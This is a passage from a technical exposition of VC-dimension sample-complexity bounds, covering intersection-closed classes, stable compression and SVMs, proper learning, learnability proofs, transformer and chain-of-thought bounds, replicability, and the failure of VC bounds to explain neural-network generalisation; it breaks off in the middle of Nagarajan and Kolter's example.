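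The dependence on k is much less settled. Half-spaces in n dimensions have k = n + 2, so the upper bound grows like n³ log n, while the lower bound grows like n. The upper bound also has a large constant. With the value of 2^17 that the proof allows, the bound in the running example (n = 9, so d = 10 and k = 11) is about 45 billion examples. Specialised learners do far better for several important classes.

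### The closure algorithm

A class is intersection-closed if, for any collection of its hypotheses, it also contains the hypothesis that labels a point positive exactly when all of them do. Axis-parallel rectangles (including the empty one), monomials, and sets of at most d points are all intersection-closed classes. The closure algorithm returns the hypothesis that labels a point positive exactly when every hypothesis consistent with the sample does. For rectangles, this is the smallest rectangle containing the positive examples.

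As with rectangles, the output always lies inside the target, and the error region is the part of the target outside the output. As more examples arrive, fewer hypotheses remain consistent, so their intersection can only grow. The error region can therefore only shrink, and once the learner labels a point correctly, it continues to do so.

This removes the logarithm by applying the earlier argument to the error region after the first half of the sample, instead of to the disagreement region. The final error region lies inside that earlier error region, so when the VC bound is applied there, the remaining logarithm is only about log(pm/d), where p is the probability of the earlier error region. By induction on the sample size, p is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, so this logarithm is constant apart from the confidence term.

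This step doesn't work for an arbitrary consistent learner. The second half of the sample may rule out the learner's first hypothesis, and the next one may err on different points.

Hanneke proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the closure algorithm has an error of at most

(21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m.

Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner had earlier obtained a bound with d log d in place of d and asked whether the remaining logarithm was necessary. Malte Darnstädt removed it at about the same time as Hanneke, but with a larger constant.

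### Support vector machines

Half-spaces are not intersection-closed, since the intersection of two half-spaces is usually a wedge. The support vector machine (SVM) chooses the consistent half-space whose boundary is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. In n dimensions, at most n + 1 of the examples are enough to determine this boundary, and deleting any of the others does not move it.

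This makes the SVM a stable compression scheme. A compression scheme of size ℓ selects at most ℓ examples from the sample and uses them to reconstruct a rule that labels the whole sample correctly. It is stable if deleting an unselected example never changes the selection.

Setting aside one of m + 1 examples at random, as in the argument for the star number, bounds the expected error. If that example is not among the ℓ that the scheme would select from all m + 1, training without it gives the same rule as training with it, and that rule labels it correctly. The expected error is therefore at most ℓ/(m + 1).

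Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this argument for the SVM in their 1974 book. Chervonenkis later recalled that they had proved the average bound in 1966, before they announced their uniform law. In the book, they in effect asked for the corresponding high-probability bound without an extra logarithm, and the question stayed open until 2020.

For compression schemes in general, the standard proof takes a union bound over all the ways to select ℓ examples from m. There are up to (em/ℓ)^ℓ of these, which brings back a term ℓ log(m/ℓ), and the error of some unstable schemes does include this term. Bousquet and colleagues avoid it for stable schemes by taking the union bound over a much coarser set of choices.

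The proof divides the sample into 2ℓ blocks of nearly equal size and considers every way to choose ℓ of them. There are fewer than 4^ℓ choices, however large m is. The examples that the scheme selects from the full sample lie in at most ℓ blocks, so at least one choice contains them all. Because the scheme is stable, we can delete the other blocks one example at a time without changing the selection, so training on the chosen blocks alone gives the same rule as training on the full sample.

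That rule also labels the other ℓ blocks correctly, and these contain about m/2 examples that played no part in its training. For any one choice of blocks fixed in advance, a rule with error above ε passes this test with probability at most about e^(−εm/2). A union bound over the choices gives a failure probability of about 4^ℓ · e^(−εm/2). More exactly, for m > 2ℓ, the error is with probability at least 1 − δ less than

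(2/(m − 2ℓ)) · (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

With ℓ = n + 1, the SVM's sample complexity is of order n/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ), which matches the lower bound for all learners. This was the first proof that some proper learner is optimal for half-spaces. The SVM can be computed efficiently. The guarantee does not extend to every method for finding a separating half-space.

The theorem also covers the closure algorithm, which is a stable compression scheme of size d. For the smallest rectangle, the scheme selects a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest positive example. With ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 2,040 examples for this learner, fewer than the 2,400 required by the four-strip argument. The table compares the guarantees for d = 10 and δ = 0.01.

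| ε | Any consistent hypothesis, VC bound | Closure algorithm, Hanneke's bound | Stable compression of size 10 | Lower bound for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 3,010 | 390 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 29,500 | 30,100 | 3,710 | 456 |
| 0.001 | 367,000 | 301,000 | 37,000 | 4,600 |

Unlike most results that remove the logarithm, this one gives a better bound at ordinary sample sizes. In the running example, it requires about an eighth as many examples as the VC bound, and a quarter of the 14,750 that the best general vote requires.

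Maximum classes, which attain the Sauer–Shelah limit on every finite set of at least d points, also have optimal proper learners. Intervals on the line form one such class. Jérémie Chalopin and colleagues showed in 2019 that every maximum class has a proper stable compression scheme of size d. A class with an infinite hollow star number cannot have a proper stable scheme of any bounded size, since such a scheme would contradict the lower bound.

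Stable compression also settles a case that the general upper bound does not cover. Let H consist of the single-point rules on the whole numbers, without the "all no" rule. For any finite list of numbers, H contains a rule whose point is not on the list, so that rule answers "no" on the whole list. The hollow star number is therefore only 2. But a vote among many of these rules is "no" everywhere, and no rule in H does that, so the construction that replaces a vote with a rule from H fails.

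A simple proper learner nevertheless succeeds. If the sample contains a "yes", that example identifies the target. Otherwise, the learner guesses the number just after the largest one in the sample. This is a stable scheme of size 1, since the output depends only on the "yes" or the largest number, and it needs order (1/ε) log(1/δ) examples. Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether the hollow star number, together with d, determines the proper sample complexity of every class.

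### Proper learning in other settings

For some classes, proper learners also need the extra logarithmic factor when the distribution may change after training. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, measure a hypothesis by its worst error over all reweightings of P within a fixed statistical distance ρ. This worst error is a non-decreasing function of the hypothesis's ordinary error. An optimal ordinary learner therefore gives an optimal robust one, and if proper learners need the logarithmic factor for a class in ordinary learning, they need it here too. For the chi-square divergence, a common measure of this distance, the optimal sample size is of order (ρ/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) when ε is small compared with ρ.

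In online learning, an adversary presents one example in each of T rounds, and the learner must commit to a rule before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension, L, replaces the VC dimension, and an improper learner makes at most L mistakes. A deterministic proper learner can be wrong in every round even on single-point rules, because the adversary can always present the point the learner has just named, with the label "no". A proper learner therefore has to choose its rule at random. Chase and Mehalel prove that such a learner can always keep its expected number of mistakes to order L log T, and that some classes require this many. The best earlier upper bound had a factor of log⁶ T.

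Their lower bound again uses single-point rules, now on n = T/log T points. If the learner names a point uniformly at random each time, it errs with probability 1/n per round, which gives an expected log T mistakes over T rounds. If it names only points that the adversary has not yet labelled "no", the adversary can go through them one by one, and the expected number of mistakes is 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2. This sum is also of order log T and is almost the same as the one in the coupon collector's problem.

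Requiring the learner to choose a rule from H can increase the error by far more than a logarithmic factor if the sample contains only positive examples while the error still counts mistakes of both kinds. Suppose H has just two rules, which answer "yes" on a set A together with one extra point, b₁ or b₂. If every positive example lies in A, the sample does not determine which rule is the target. An improper learner can answer "yes" on A alone. A proper learner has to include one of the extra points, and if it picks the wrong one and that point has probability 1/2, its error is 1/2 however large the sample is.

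Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, found exactly which classes a randomised proper learner can learn in this setting. The class must have finite VC dimension. Every sample must also have a list of consistent hypotheses, of bounded length, such that only a small fraction of the list labels any given point "yes" unless the sample forces that label. The learner then picks a hypothesis from the list at random. With infinitely many extra points b₁, b₂, … instead of two, such lists exist because each hypothesis on the list can include a different extra point.

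Without randomness, the answer can depend on the axioms of set theory. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies the class with infinitely many extra points, enlarged to include all the single-point rules. The enlarged class has VC dimension 2. A deterministic learner that always included the same extra point would fail whenever that point was a likely negative, so its choice has to vary with the sample. If A is small enough, some learner can vary its choice in a way that works. If A is larger than any set obtained from the real numbers by taking power sets finitely many times, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem shows that no learner can. For any sample size and any deterministic proper learner, there are infinitely many points of A on which all samples without repeats lead to the same extra point, or else to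 a single-point rule that misses most of the target. The adversary can then concentrate the positive examples on those points. For a certain intermediate size of A, the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that a deterministic proper learner exists.

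## How is the bound used to prove that other things can be learned?

Learners that vote, or that choose carefully within the class, can need fewer examples than the VC bound requires, but each of them needs its own analysis. The VC bound covers every method that fits the sample, so researchers often use it to show that a new task can be learned at all. It is also the main lemma behind several of the optimal votes. A proof of learnability usually has four steps:

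1. Describe the task as a class of hypotheses, and say for each hypothesis which examples count as mistakes.
2. Bound the VC dimension of these error sets, or count the patterns they can form on m examples.
3. Show that some hypothesis fits every possible sample, and give a way to find one.
4. Put the dimension or the count into the bound and solve for the sample size.

In ordinary classification, the error sets have the same growth function as the hypotheses, so we can work with H directly. In other tasks, a mistake may be defined differently, for example as one wrong entry in a long list of predictions. The proof still applies because it uses only the error sets.

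### Polygons with few sides

Suppose the target is a convex region of the plane with at most k straight sides, which is an intersection of at most k half-planes. Half-planes have VC dimension d = 3. The labels an intersection gives to m points depend only on the labels its k half-planes give them. So if a class produces at most Π(m) labellings of m points, intersections of k of its members produce at most Π(m)^k. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this is at most (em/d)^(dk).

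Once this number is below 2^m, the intersections cannot shatter m points. Blumer and colleagues check that this happens at m = 2dk log₂(3k), so the VC dimension of k-fold intersections is less than

2dk log₂(3k).

The same limit holds for k-fold unions. For four half-planes it is 24 log₂ 12, or about 86.

The true value is 2k + 1, which is 9 for k = 4. To see that it is at least 2k + 1, suppose 2k + 1 points are spaced evenly around a circle. In any labelling, the "no" points form at most k runs of neighbours, and a separate half-plane can cut off each run. To see that it is no larger, consider any 2k + 2 points. If one lies inside the convex hull of the others, no convex region can contain the others and exclude it. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex polygon, and we can label them alternately "yes" and "no". With only k half-planes, one would have to cut off two of the k +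 1 "no" corners, and it would also cut off a "yes" corner between them.

The table gives the sample sizes for k = 4 and ε = δ = 0.01, solving the VC bound numerically each time.

| What goes into the bound | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| VC dimension of at most 86 | 240,000 |
| At most (2em/3)^12 labellings of 2m points | 40,300 |
| VC dimension of exactly 9 | 26,700 |

The first two rows use the same information about half-planes. The first is six times larger because it converts a count of labellings into a dimension and then back into a count, and each conversion loosens the bound. Putting the count into the bound directly is therefore often better.

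The learner still has to find a consistent polygon. Blumer and colleagues cite an algorithm by Herbert Edelsbrunner and Franco Preparata that finds one with the fewest possible sides, in time of order m log m. If the target has at most four sides, so does the output, and 26,700 examples are enough. The algorithm does not need k as an input. The class of all convex polygons has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size works for every target, but each target has a sufficient sample size, which depends on its number of sides.

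### When a consistent hypothesis can be found quickly

A guarantee about consistent hypotheses is of little practical use if finding one takes too long. Blumer and colleagues consider a family of classes, one for each number n of input variables, such as half-spaces in n dimensions. The family is properly polynomially learnable if some algorithm meets the PAC standard, always outputs a member of the class, and needs a number of examples and an amount of time that grow only polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. They prove that this is possible if and only if two conditions hold:

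- The VC dimension grows at most polynomially in n.
- Some randomised polynomial-time algorithm, given any sample labelled by a member of the class, finds a consistent hypothesis with at least a fixed probability γ > 0.

The conditions are sufficient because a learner can draw enough examples for the VC bound to fail with probability at most δ/2, then run the search up to (1/γ) ln(2/δ) times, checking each output against the sample. The probability that every attempt fails is at most δ/2. For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this takes at most 53 attempts.

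To prove the converse, we turn a learner into a search algorithm. Given a list of m labelled examples, we train the learner on random draws from the list, with ε = 1/(m + 1) and δ = 1/2. A hypothesis that mislabels even one example on the list has error at least 1/m under this distribution, which is more than ε. So with probability at least 1/2, the learner's output fits the whole list. The VC dimension must also be polynomial, because every learner needs a number of examples proportional to it.

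The converse can also be used to prove that proper learning is hard. The class of unions of two half-spaces in n dimensions has a VC dimension below 4(n + 1) log₂ 6, or about 10.3(n + 1), so a modest sample is enough to learn from. But deciding whether any such union fits a given sample is NP-complete. The class therefore has no proper polynomial-time learner unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most researchers think unlikely.

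Sometimes the learner can avoid the difficulty by choosing its hypothesis from a larger class. Consider formulas with two terms, such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". Finding one that fits a sample is again NP-complete. But this formula is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", a conjunction of clauses with two inputs each. Such conjunctions are easy to learn, because the learner can start with every possible clause and delete those that some positive example violates.

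The larger class needs more data. With 20 inputs and ε = δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound requires about 4,900 examples for two-term formulas and about 111,000 for the larger class, using Blumer and colleagues' count of conjunctions. In the previous section, requiring a hypothesis from H could increase the number of examples needed. Here that requirement increases computing time, and the learner saves that time by using the larger class and more examples.

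### Half-spaces and linear programming

Half-spaces meet both conditions. Their VC dimension is n + 1, and a consistent half-space is a solution to a system of linear inequalities with one inequality per example. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 linear programming algorithm solves such systems in polynomial time.

That statement depends on how we count time. Karmarkar's algorithm takes more steps when the numbers in the data have more digits. Blumer and colleagues also considered a model in which each addition, multiplication or comparison of real numbers counts as one step. They left open whether half-spaces are polynomially learnable in that model, using any type of hypothesis.

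The first learner whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the digits was improper, meaning that its output need not be a half-space. It appeared in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms and Its Application to Halfspace Learning* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and Kane, 2022). A proper learner came only after progress on linear programming, because by the converse just described it would have yielded a randomised method for solving systems of linear inequalities in a number of steps independent of the digits.

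Whether any algorithm could solve linear programs in this way was long an open question, and Steve Smale listed it in 1998 among the main mathematical problems for the 21st century. OpenAI settled it on 24 November 2026 by releasing an AI-discovered algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. Sophie Huiberts reported the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), as did Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). Together with the VC bound, the algorithm makes half-spaces properly polynomially learnable in the model for which Blumer and colleagues had left the question open. It does not change the number of examples needed, and Karmarkar's algorithm was already polynomial for data of ordinary precision.

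### Hypotheses that grow with the sample

For some classes, finding the simplest consistent hypothesis is computationally hard, but finding a fairly simple one is easy. Suppose the target is a union of s rectangles in the plane. Finding the smallest number of rectangles that cover all the positive examples and no negative ones is NP-hard. A fast greedy method repeatedly chooses the rectangle that covers the most remaining positive examples and no negative ones, until every positive example is covered. For a sample of m examples, it uses at most s ln m + 1 rectangles.

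The number of rectangles now increases with the sample, so no fixed class contains every possible output. Blumer and colleagues handle this with a theorem named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. For each sample size m and target complexity s, consider all the hypotheses that the algorithm might output. Suppose the algorithm runs in polynomial time, always fits the sample, and has a set of possible outputs of VC dimension at most p(s)m^α, for some polynomial p and some α below 1. Then it learns with

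m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), ((8p(s)/ε) log₂(13/ε))^(1/(1−α)) )

examples. The proof applies the VC bound separately at each sample size. The set of possible outputs at size m is fixed before the draw, so the bound holds for it. The richness of this set increases more slowly than m, so the guaranteed error still tends to zero.

The condition α < 1 excludes memorisation, since an algorithm that stores all m labels can shatter m points. The number of examples needed can still be very large when α is between 0 and 1. With p(s) = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 82,800 examples for α = 0 and about 6.8 billion for α = 1/2.

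The greedy method for rectangles does much better, because the number of rectangles grows only like ln m. If the target is made of three rectangles and ε = δ = 0.01, counting labellings as for the polygons shows that about 649,000 examples are enough, with at most 41 rectangles in the output. A learner that could always find three consistent rectangles would need about 39,200. The same method works for unions or intersections of hypotheses from any class that has finite VC dimension and a polynomial-time algorithm for finding consistent hypotheses.

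The theorem also connects learning with data compression. If a polynomial-time algorithm can always describe a consistent hypothesis in p(s)m^α bits, it has at most 2^(p(s)m^α) possible outputs. The set of these outputs then has VC dimension at most p(s)m^α, so by the theorem the algorithm learns.

### Random samples as ε-nets

The recipe also gives the size of the ε-nets mentioned earlier, sets of points that include at least one from every region of probability above ε. Take a family of regions with VC dimension d as the hypothesis class, and let the target answer "no" everywhere. Each region is then its own error region, so by the VC bound a random sample of order

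(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

points is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ. To show that a net exists, any δ below 1 is enough, and the size is then of order (d/ε) log(1/ε). Haussler and Welzl proved this for finite sets of points in 1987, and Blumer and colleagues extended it to arbitrary distributions.

For example, suppose a town has a million houses, and we want to choose some of them so that every disc containing more than 1 per cent of the houses contains a chosen one. Discs in the plane have VC dimension 3, so the VC bound shows that about 8,800 random choices succeed with probability at least 1/2. The figure would be the same for a billion houses.

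Placing points deliberately can require fewer of them than sampling at random. For example, 99 evenly spaced points are enough to hit every interval longer than 0.01 between 0 and 1, but about 690 uniformly random points are needed for an even chance of doing so. The difference comes from the same logarithmic factor as in the coupon example.

### People who respond to the rule

In strategic classification, people change their own data to obtain a favourable decision. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, give the example of applicants who retake exams after a university publishes its admission rule. If a person at point x can move anywhere in a neighbourhood of x, the effective rule labels x "yes" when the published rule labels any point in that neighbourhood "yes". To use the VC bound, we need the VC dimension of the effective rules.

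If everyone can move a distance of up to 1, a half-plane's effective rule is the same half-plane with its boundary shifted by 1. The effective rules are therefore still half-planes, so movement does not raise their VC dimension above 3.

In general, though, movement can make an easy class unlearnable. For each subset S of the numbers 1 to n, let x_S be the sum of 10^(−j) over all j in S, and let f_S be the rule whose value is "yes" only at the points i + x_S for i in S. For S = {1, 3}, these points are 1.101 and 3.101. Different subsets give different decimals, so no two rules have the value "yes" at the same point, and the VC dimension is at most 1.

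Now suppose people can move up to 1/3 in either direction. Someone at i + 1/3 can reach every point from i to i + 2/3, so the effective answer there is "yes" exactly when i is in S. The effective rules therefore shatter the n points 1 + 1/3, 2 + 1/3, …, n + 1/3. Filmus and colleagues use a more elaborate version to construct a single class on the line that has VC dimension 1, but whose effective rules have infinite VC dimension for every positive radius of movement.

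These rules have a code hidden in their decimals. Filmus and colleagues prove that such failures cannot occur if one formula describes all the rules, another describes the neighbourhoods, and both use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and the usual logical operations, including "there exists". Each rule corresponds to a choice of real-valued parameters in the first formula. The formula for the effective rule adds one more "there exists", so it is of the same kind, and every class described by such a formula has finite VC dimension. Sine is not permitted because it would allow the class of signs of sin(θx), which has infinite VC dimension.

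To get a sample size, they use the VC bound in its growth-function form. If a class produces at most Cm^k labellings of m points, then every consistent learner needs at most order

(k log(k/ε) + log C + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The proof is the usual one, with this count in place of the limit from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The exponent k can be smaller than the VC dimension. Half-planes, for instance, produce at most m² − m + 2 labellings of m points, so intersections of four of them produce at most order m^8, although their VC dimension is 9.

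The general theorem does not give explicit constants, because it relies on results from logic that show only that suitable constants exist. For descriptions whose only quantifiers are "there exists" at the beginning, Filmus and colleagues derive explicit bounds on both the VC dimension and the sample size. These bounds apply to neighbourhoods defined by many common distances.

### Transformers

For large models, bounding the VC dimension is the hard step. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words). In its attention layers, each position collects information from earlier positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study transformers with L layers and W adjustable real parameters that map a sequence to a single yes/no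 answer. They prove that the VC dimension is at most of order

LW log(TW),

and that for some architectures it is at least of order LW log(TW/L).

The upper bound comes from counting the labellings that the network can produce on N fixed input sequences as its parameters vary. The parameters determine many discrete outcomes, such as which units are active and which positions have the highest attention scores. Within any set of parameters that give the same outcomes, the output is a polynomial in the parameters. The outcomes depend on the signs of other polynomials. Comparing the attention scores of every pair of positions, for each position that collects information and each of up to order W attention heads, takes order NWT³ polynomials per layer.

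Hugh Warren proved that M polynomials of degree D in W variables can produce at most about (MD/W)^W combinations of signs, up to a constant inside the bracket. If the network shatters the N sequences, it produces 2^N labellings, so 2^N can't exceed the upper limit that Warren's theorem gives. Taking logarithms then bounds N, and so the VC dimension. The number of polynomials is large, but it affects this bound only through its logarithm, which appears once for each layer and is multiplied by W.

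The proof of the lower bound uses a transformer that looks up labels in its own input. With 1,025 positions, the input has room for all 1,024 strings of ten bits. One attention step selects one position, and the string there sets ten labels at once. Repeating this in every layer, for a number of groups proportional to W, gives the factor LW log T.

With these bounds, the recipe gives a sample size for any transformer in the class that fits the training labels. Multiplying the input length by a thousand adds only a constant times LW to the dimension. But Yang and colleagues assume hard attention, in which a position uses only the earlier positions with the highest score, whereas practical models weight all earlier positions with a smooth exponential formula. The known bounds for simpler networks that use such smooth functions are much worse. The theorem also does not provide a way to find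 parameters that fit the data.

### Long outputs

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the training data include these steps, teacher forcing means choosing a model that correctly predicts every next token in them, given the correct tokens before it. The model's error set is then the set of inputs for which it gets at least one step wrong.

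For inputs of T tokens and outputs of T′ tokens, Yang and colleagues prove that order LW log((T + T′)W) examples are enough for any transformer consistent with all the steps to reach a fixed accuracy and confidence. A general argument based on the VC dimension of single steps gave a bound with an extra factor of log T′, which they remove by counting whole outputs. They also show that every learner that uses such data needs at least order LW log((T + T′)W/L) examples for some architecture, so teacher forcing is close to optimal for transformers.

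A simpler task shows how the output length affects the bound. Let each example be a list of T points with all their labels, and count a prediction as wrong if it gets any label on the list wrong. The patterns of mistakes on 2m lists depend only on the labels of at most 2mT points, so there are at most (2emT/d)^d patterns. The bracketed term in the VC bound therefore grows by d log₂ T. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, using lists of 1,024 points raises the sufficient sample size from 29,500 to about 51,000.

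This logarithm is necessary for the learner mentioned earlier, which picks a consistent hypothesis uniformly at random. In the example from *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, the points form d blocks, and each point in a block has a q-bit name. Each hypothesis outputs "yes" on at most one point per block, so the VC dimension is d, and the target outputs "no" everywhere. For each block and each of the q bit positions, one list contains all the points in the block whose names have a 1 in that position. These dq lists have a total probability of 8ε, divided equally among them, and a harmless list has the remaining probability.

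Suppose u of a block's q lists have not yet appeared. A consistent rule can place its "yes" on any of the 2^u points that lie on none of the lists seen so far, or on no point at all. Half of those 2^u points lie on any given unseen list, so a random consistent rule is wrong on that list with probability 2^(u−1)/(2^u + 1), which is at least 1/3. The learner therefore has to see most of the dq lists to do well. With at most dq/(32ε) examples, its error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/8. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and lists of up to 1,024 points, q is 10 and dq/(32ε) is about 312. For lists of up to about a million points, q is 20 and the number of examples doubles.

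The best learner avoids the logarithm by using the one-inclusion graph and a vote instead of a single consistent hypothesis. The same paper proves a similar result for chains of thought. The sample size needed to learn entire outputs depends on the richness of the rule that produces one token, and repeating the rule does not increase it.

This is compatible with the lower bound for transformers, which does increase with T′. A transformer must process a longer sequence to produce a longer output, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. That makes the class of single-step rules richer.

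### Getting the same answer twice

The VC bound limits the error of every consistent hypothesis, but a learner may output different consistent hypotheses on different samples. A learner is replicable if it outputs exactly the same hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ρ when run on two independent samples with the same random seed. Other researchers could then verify a result with their own data.

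Exact agreement can be much harder to achieve than low error. A replicably learnable class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, the quantity that governs online learning. Half-lines on the real numbers have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, so no sample size is enough to learn them replicably.

For a finite class H, the ordinary bound for consistent hypotheses is of order (log |H| + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that a replicable learner can need more examples, of order (log |H|)^(3/2)/ε up to logarithmic factors. In their example, the domain consists of d circles with k points each. Each hypothesis labels one unbroken arc of about half the points on every circle "yes", so there are k^d hypotheses.

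If k is large compared with the number of examples per circle, a sample usually doesn't distinguish an arc from the same arc shifted by one point. A replicable learner must therefore give the same output for most pairs of hypotheses that differ by such small shifts. Larsen and colleagues represent these pairs as the edges of a graph and show that every small set of hypotheses has many edges leading out of it. So the learner must give the same output for some large set of hypotheses, which contains two that are too different for one output to be accurate for both. For this example, they also construct a learner that nearly matches the lower bound when ρ is fixed.

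The VC dimension becomes relevant again under a weaker requirement called pointwise replicability, which requires only that, at each fixed point, the two runs give the same label with probability at least 1 − ρ. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies this requirement on finite and countable domains. In the realisable case, the learner trains many consistent hypotheses on separate samples and finds the fraction that label a given point "yes". It then labels the point "yes" if a random number from the shared seed is below that fraction. Two runs disagree only when the random number falls between their fractions. With 400 hypotheses, the fractions typically differ by at most 0.035. Where additional data show a clear label at a point, the learner uses that label instead.

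The VC bound ensures that the hypotheses in the ensemble are accurate. The main term in Zhang's sample size is of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/(δρ)))/(ρ²ε),

which is roughly the number of examples that the VC bound requires for one consistent hypothesis, multiplied by 1/ρ². For d = 10, ε = δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, with all constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, this is about 2.1 million examples, compared with 5,070 for ordinary learning. In the agnostic case, where Zhang determines the optimal order exactly, the corresponding figure is about 40 million.

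## What does the bound say about neural networks that fit their training data?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between them. After training, large networks often label every training example correctly. In a yes/no task, such a network is a consistent hypothesis, so the VC bound applies to it. But the VC dimension d of a large network is usually so high that the bound is above 1, and it rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 1.

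### More weights than examples

The bound falls below 1 only when m exceeds about 12d, and below 1/2, the error of a coin toss, only when m exceeds about 29d. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. With that many examples, the bound is below 1 only if d is below about 4,100, and below 1/2 only if d is below about 1,700.

Networks for this task often have more than a million weights, and their VC dimension can exceed the number of weights. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W. They also constructed networks whose VC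 dimension is at least of order WL log(W/L).

In this construction, each input specifies a list and a position, and the network must output the label at that position. The network stores each list as the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight, and the later layers extract its digits, several at a time. By the formulas for this construction, a network with 8 layers and about 1.02 million weights can shatter 10 million points, because each of a million weights stores ten labels.

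Storing the weights with limited precision makes the class finite but does not help much. With 32 bits per weight, a network with 1.65 million weights has at most 2^(52.8 million) settings, and the finite-class bound falls below 1 only after about 36.6 million examples.

As networks grow, the VC bound can also rise while the test error falls, because the VC dimension only rises with size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which the test error rose as models approached the size needed to fit the training data, then fell again as they grew beyond it.

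### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed how rich these classes are in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every label with a random category. The table gives results without explicit regularisers (techniques meant to discourage overfitting).

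| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

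One perfect fit to random categories is enough to show that the VC bound for the whole class is at least 1, and so does not limit the error. If we group the ten categories into two sets of five, the same fit is also a perfect fit to random yes/no labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class whose VC bound is below 1 can produce at most about 2^(0.42m) of the 2^m possible labellings of a sample of m examples. It therefore fits random labels with probability at most about 2^(−0.58m), which is practically zero for 50,000 images.

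The experiment also rules out any explanation that uses only the class, the sample size and the number of training mistakes. Such an explanation must give the same error bound for the Inception network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. The network trained on random labels is wrong on about 90 per cent of new images, so the bound must be at least about 90 per cent, even though the network trained on true labels is wrong on only 14 per cent.

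None of this refutes the theorem, because these networks do not meet its condition on the sample size. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about the classical theory in general, noting that a small class is sufficient for a guarantee but that a learner with a large class may still do well on a particular distribution.

Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m distinct points, where d is the number of input coordinates. The proof projects the points onto a line, gives each point a unit that switches on just before it, and solves for the output weights one at a time. The CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours,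 require 102,352 weights under this construction, about a sixteenth as many as Inception has.

### Only the networks that training reaches

One reply is that training does not choose arbitrary members of the class. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. If it reaches only a small set of networks on natural data, a bound for that set might be informative. After 2016, researchers derived many such bounds, often from the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values.

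Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this approach can fail no matter how narrowly the set is restricted. They first tested existing bounds on a five-layer network for classifying handwritten digits, trained on one example at a time. As the sample size m grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds rose at least as fast as m^(0.68). Ten times as much data divided the error by about 2.7 but multiplied the bounds by at least about 4.8. The mismatch was less severe when each training step used more examples.

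They then proved that uniform convergence can fail. Uniform convergence means that observed and true error are close for all hypotheses at once. Their simplest example is a linear rule. Each label y is +1 or −1, and each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has D random Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The learner starts with all weights at zero, adds y times the input for each training example, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

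The signal contributes 4y to this sum for every input. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). For m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 1, so the rule is wrong on about 0.004 per cent of new inputs. On a training input, the noise contributes about another 32y because it matches a term that the learner added to the weights.

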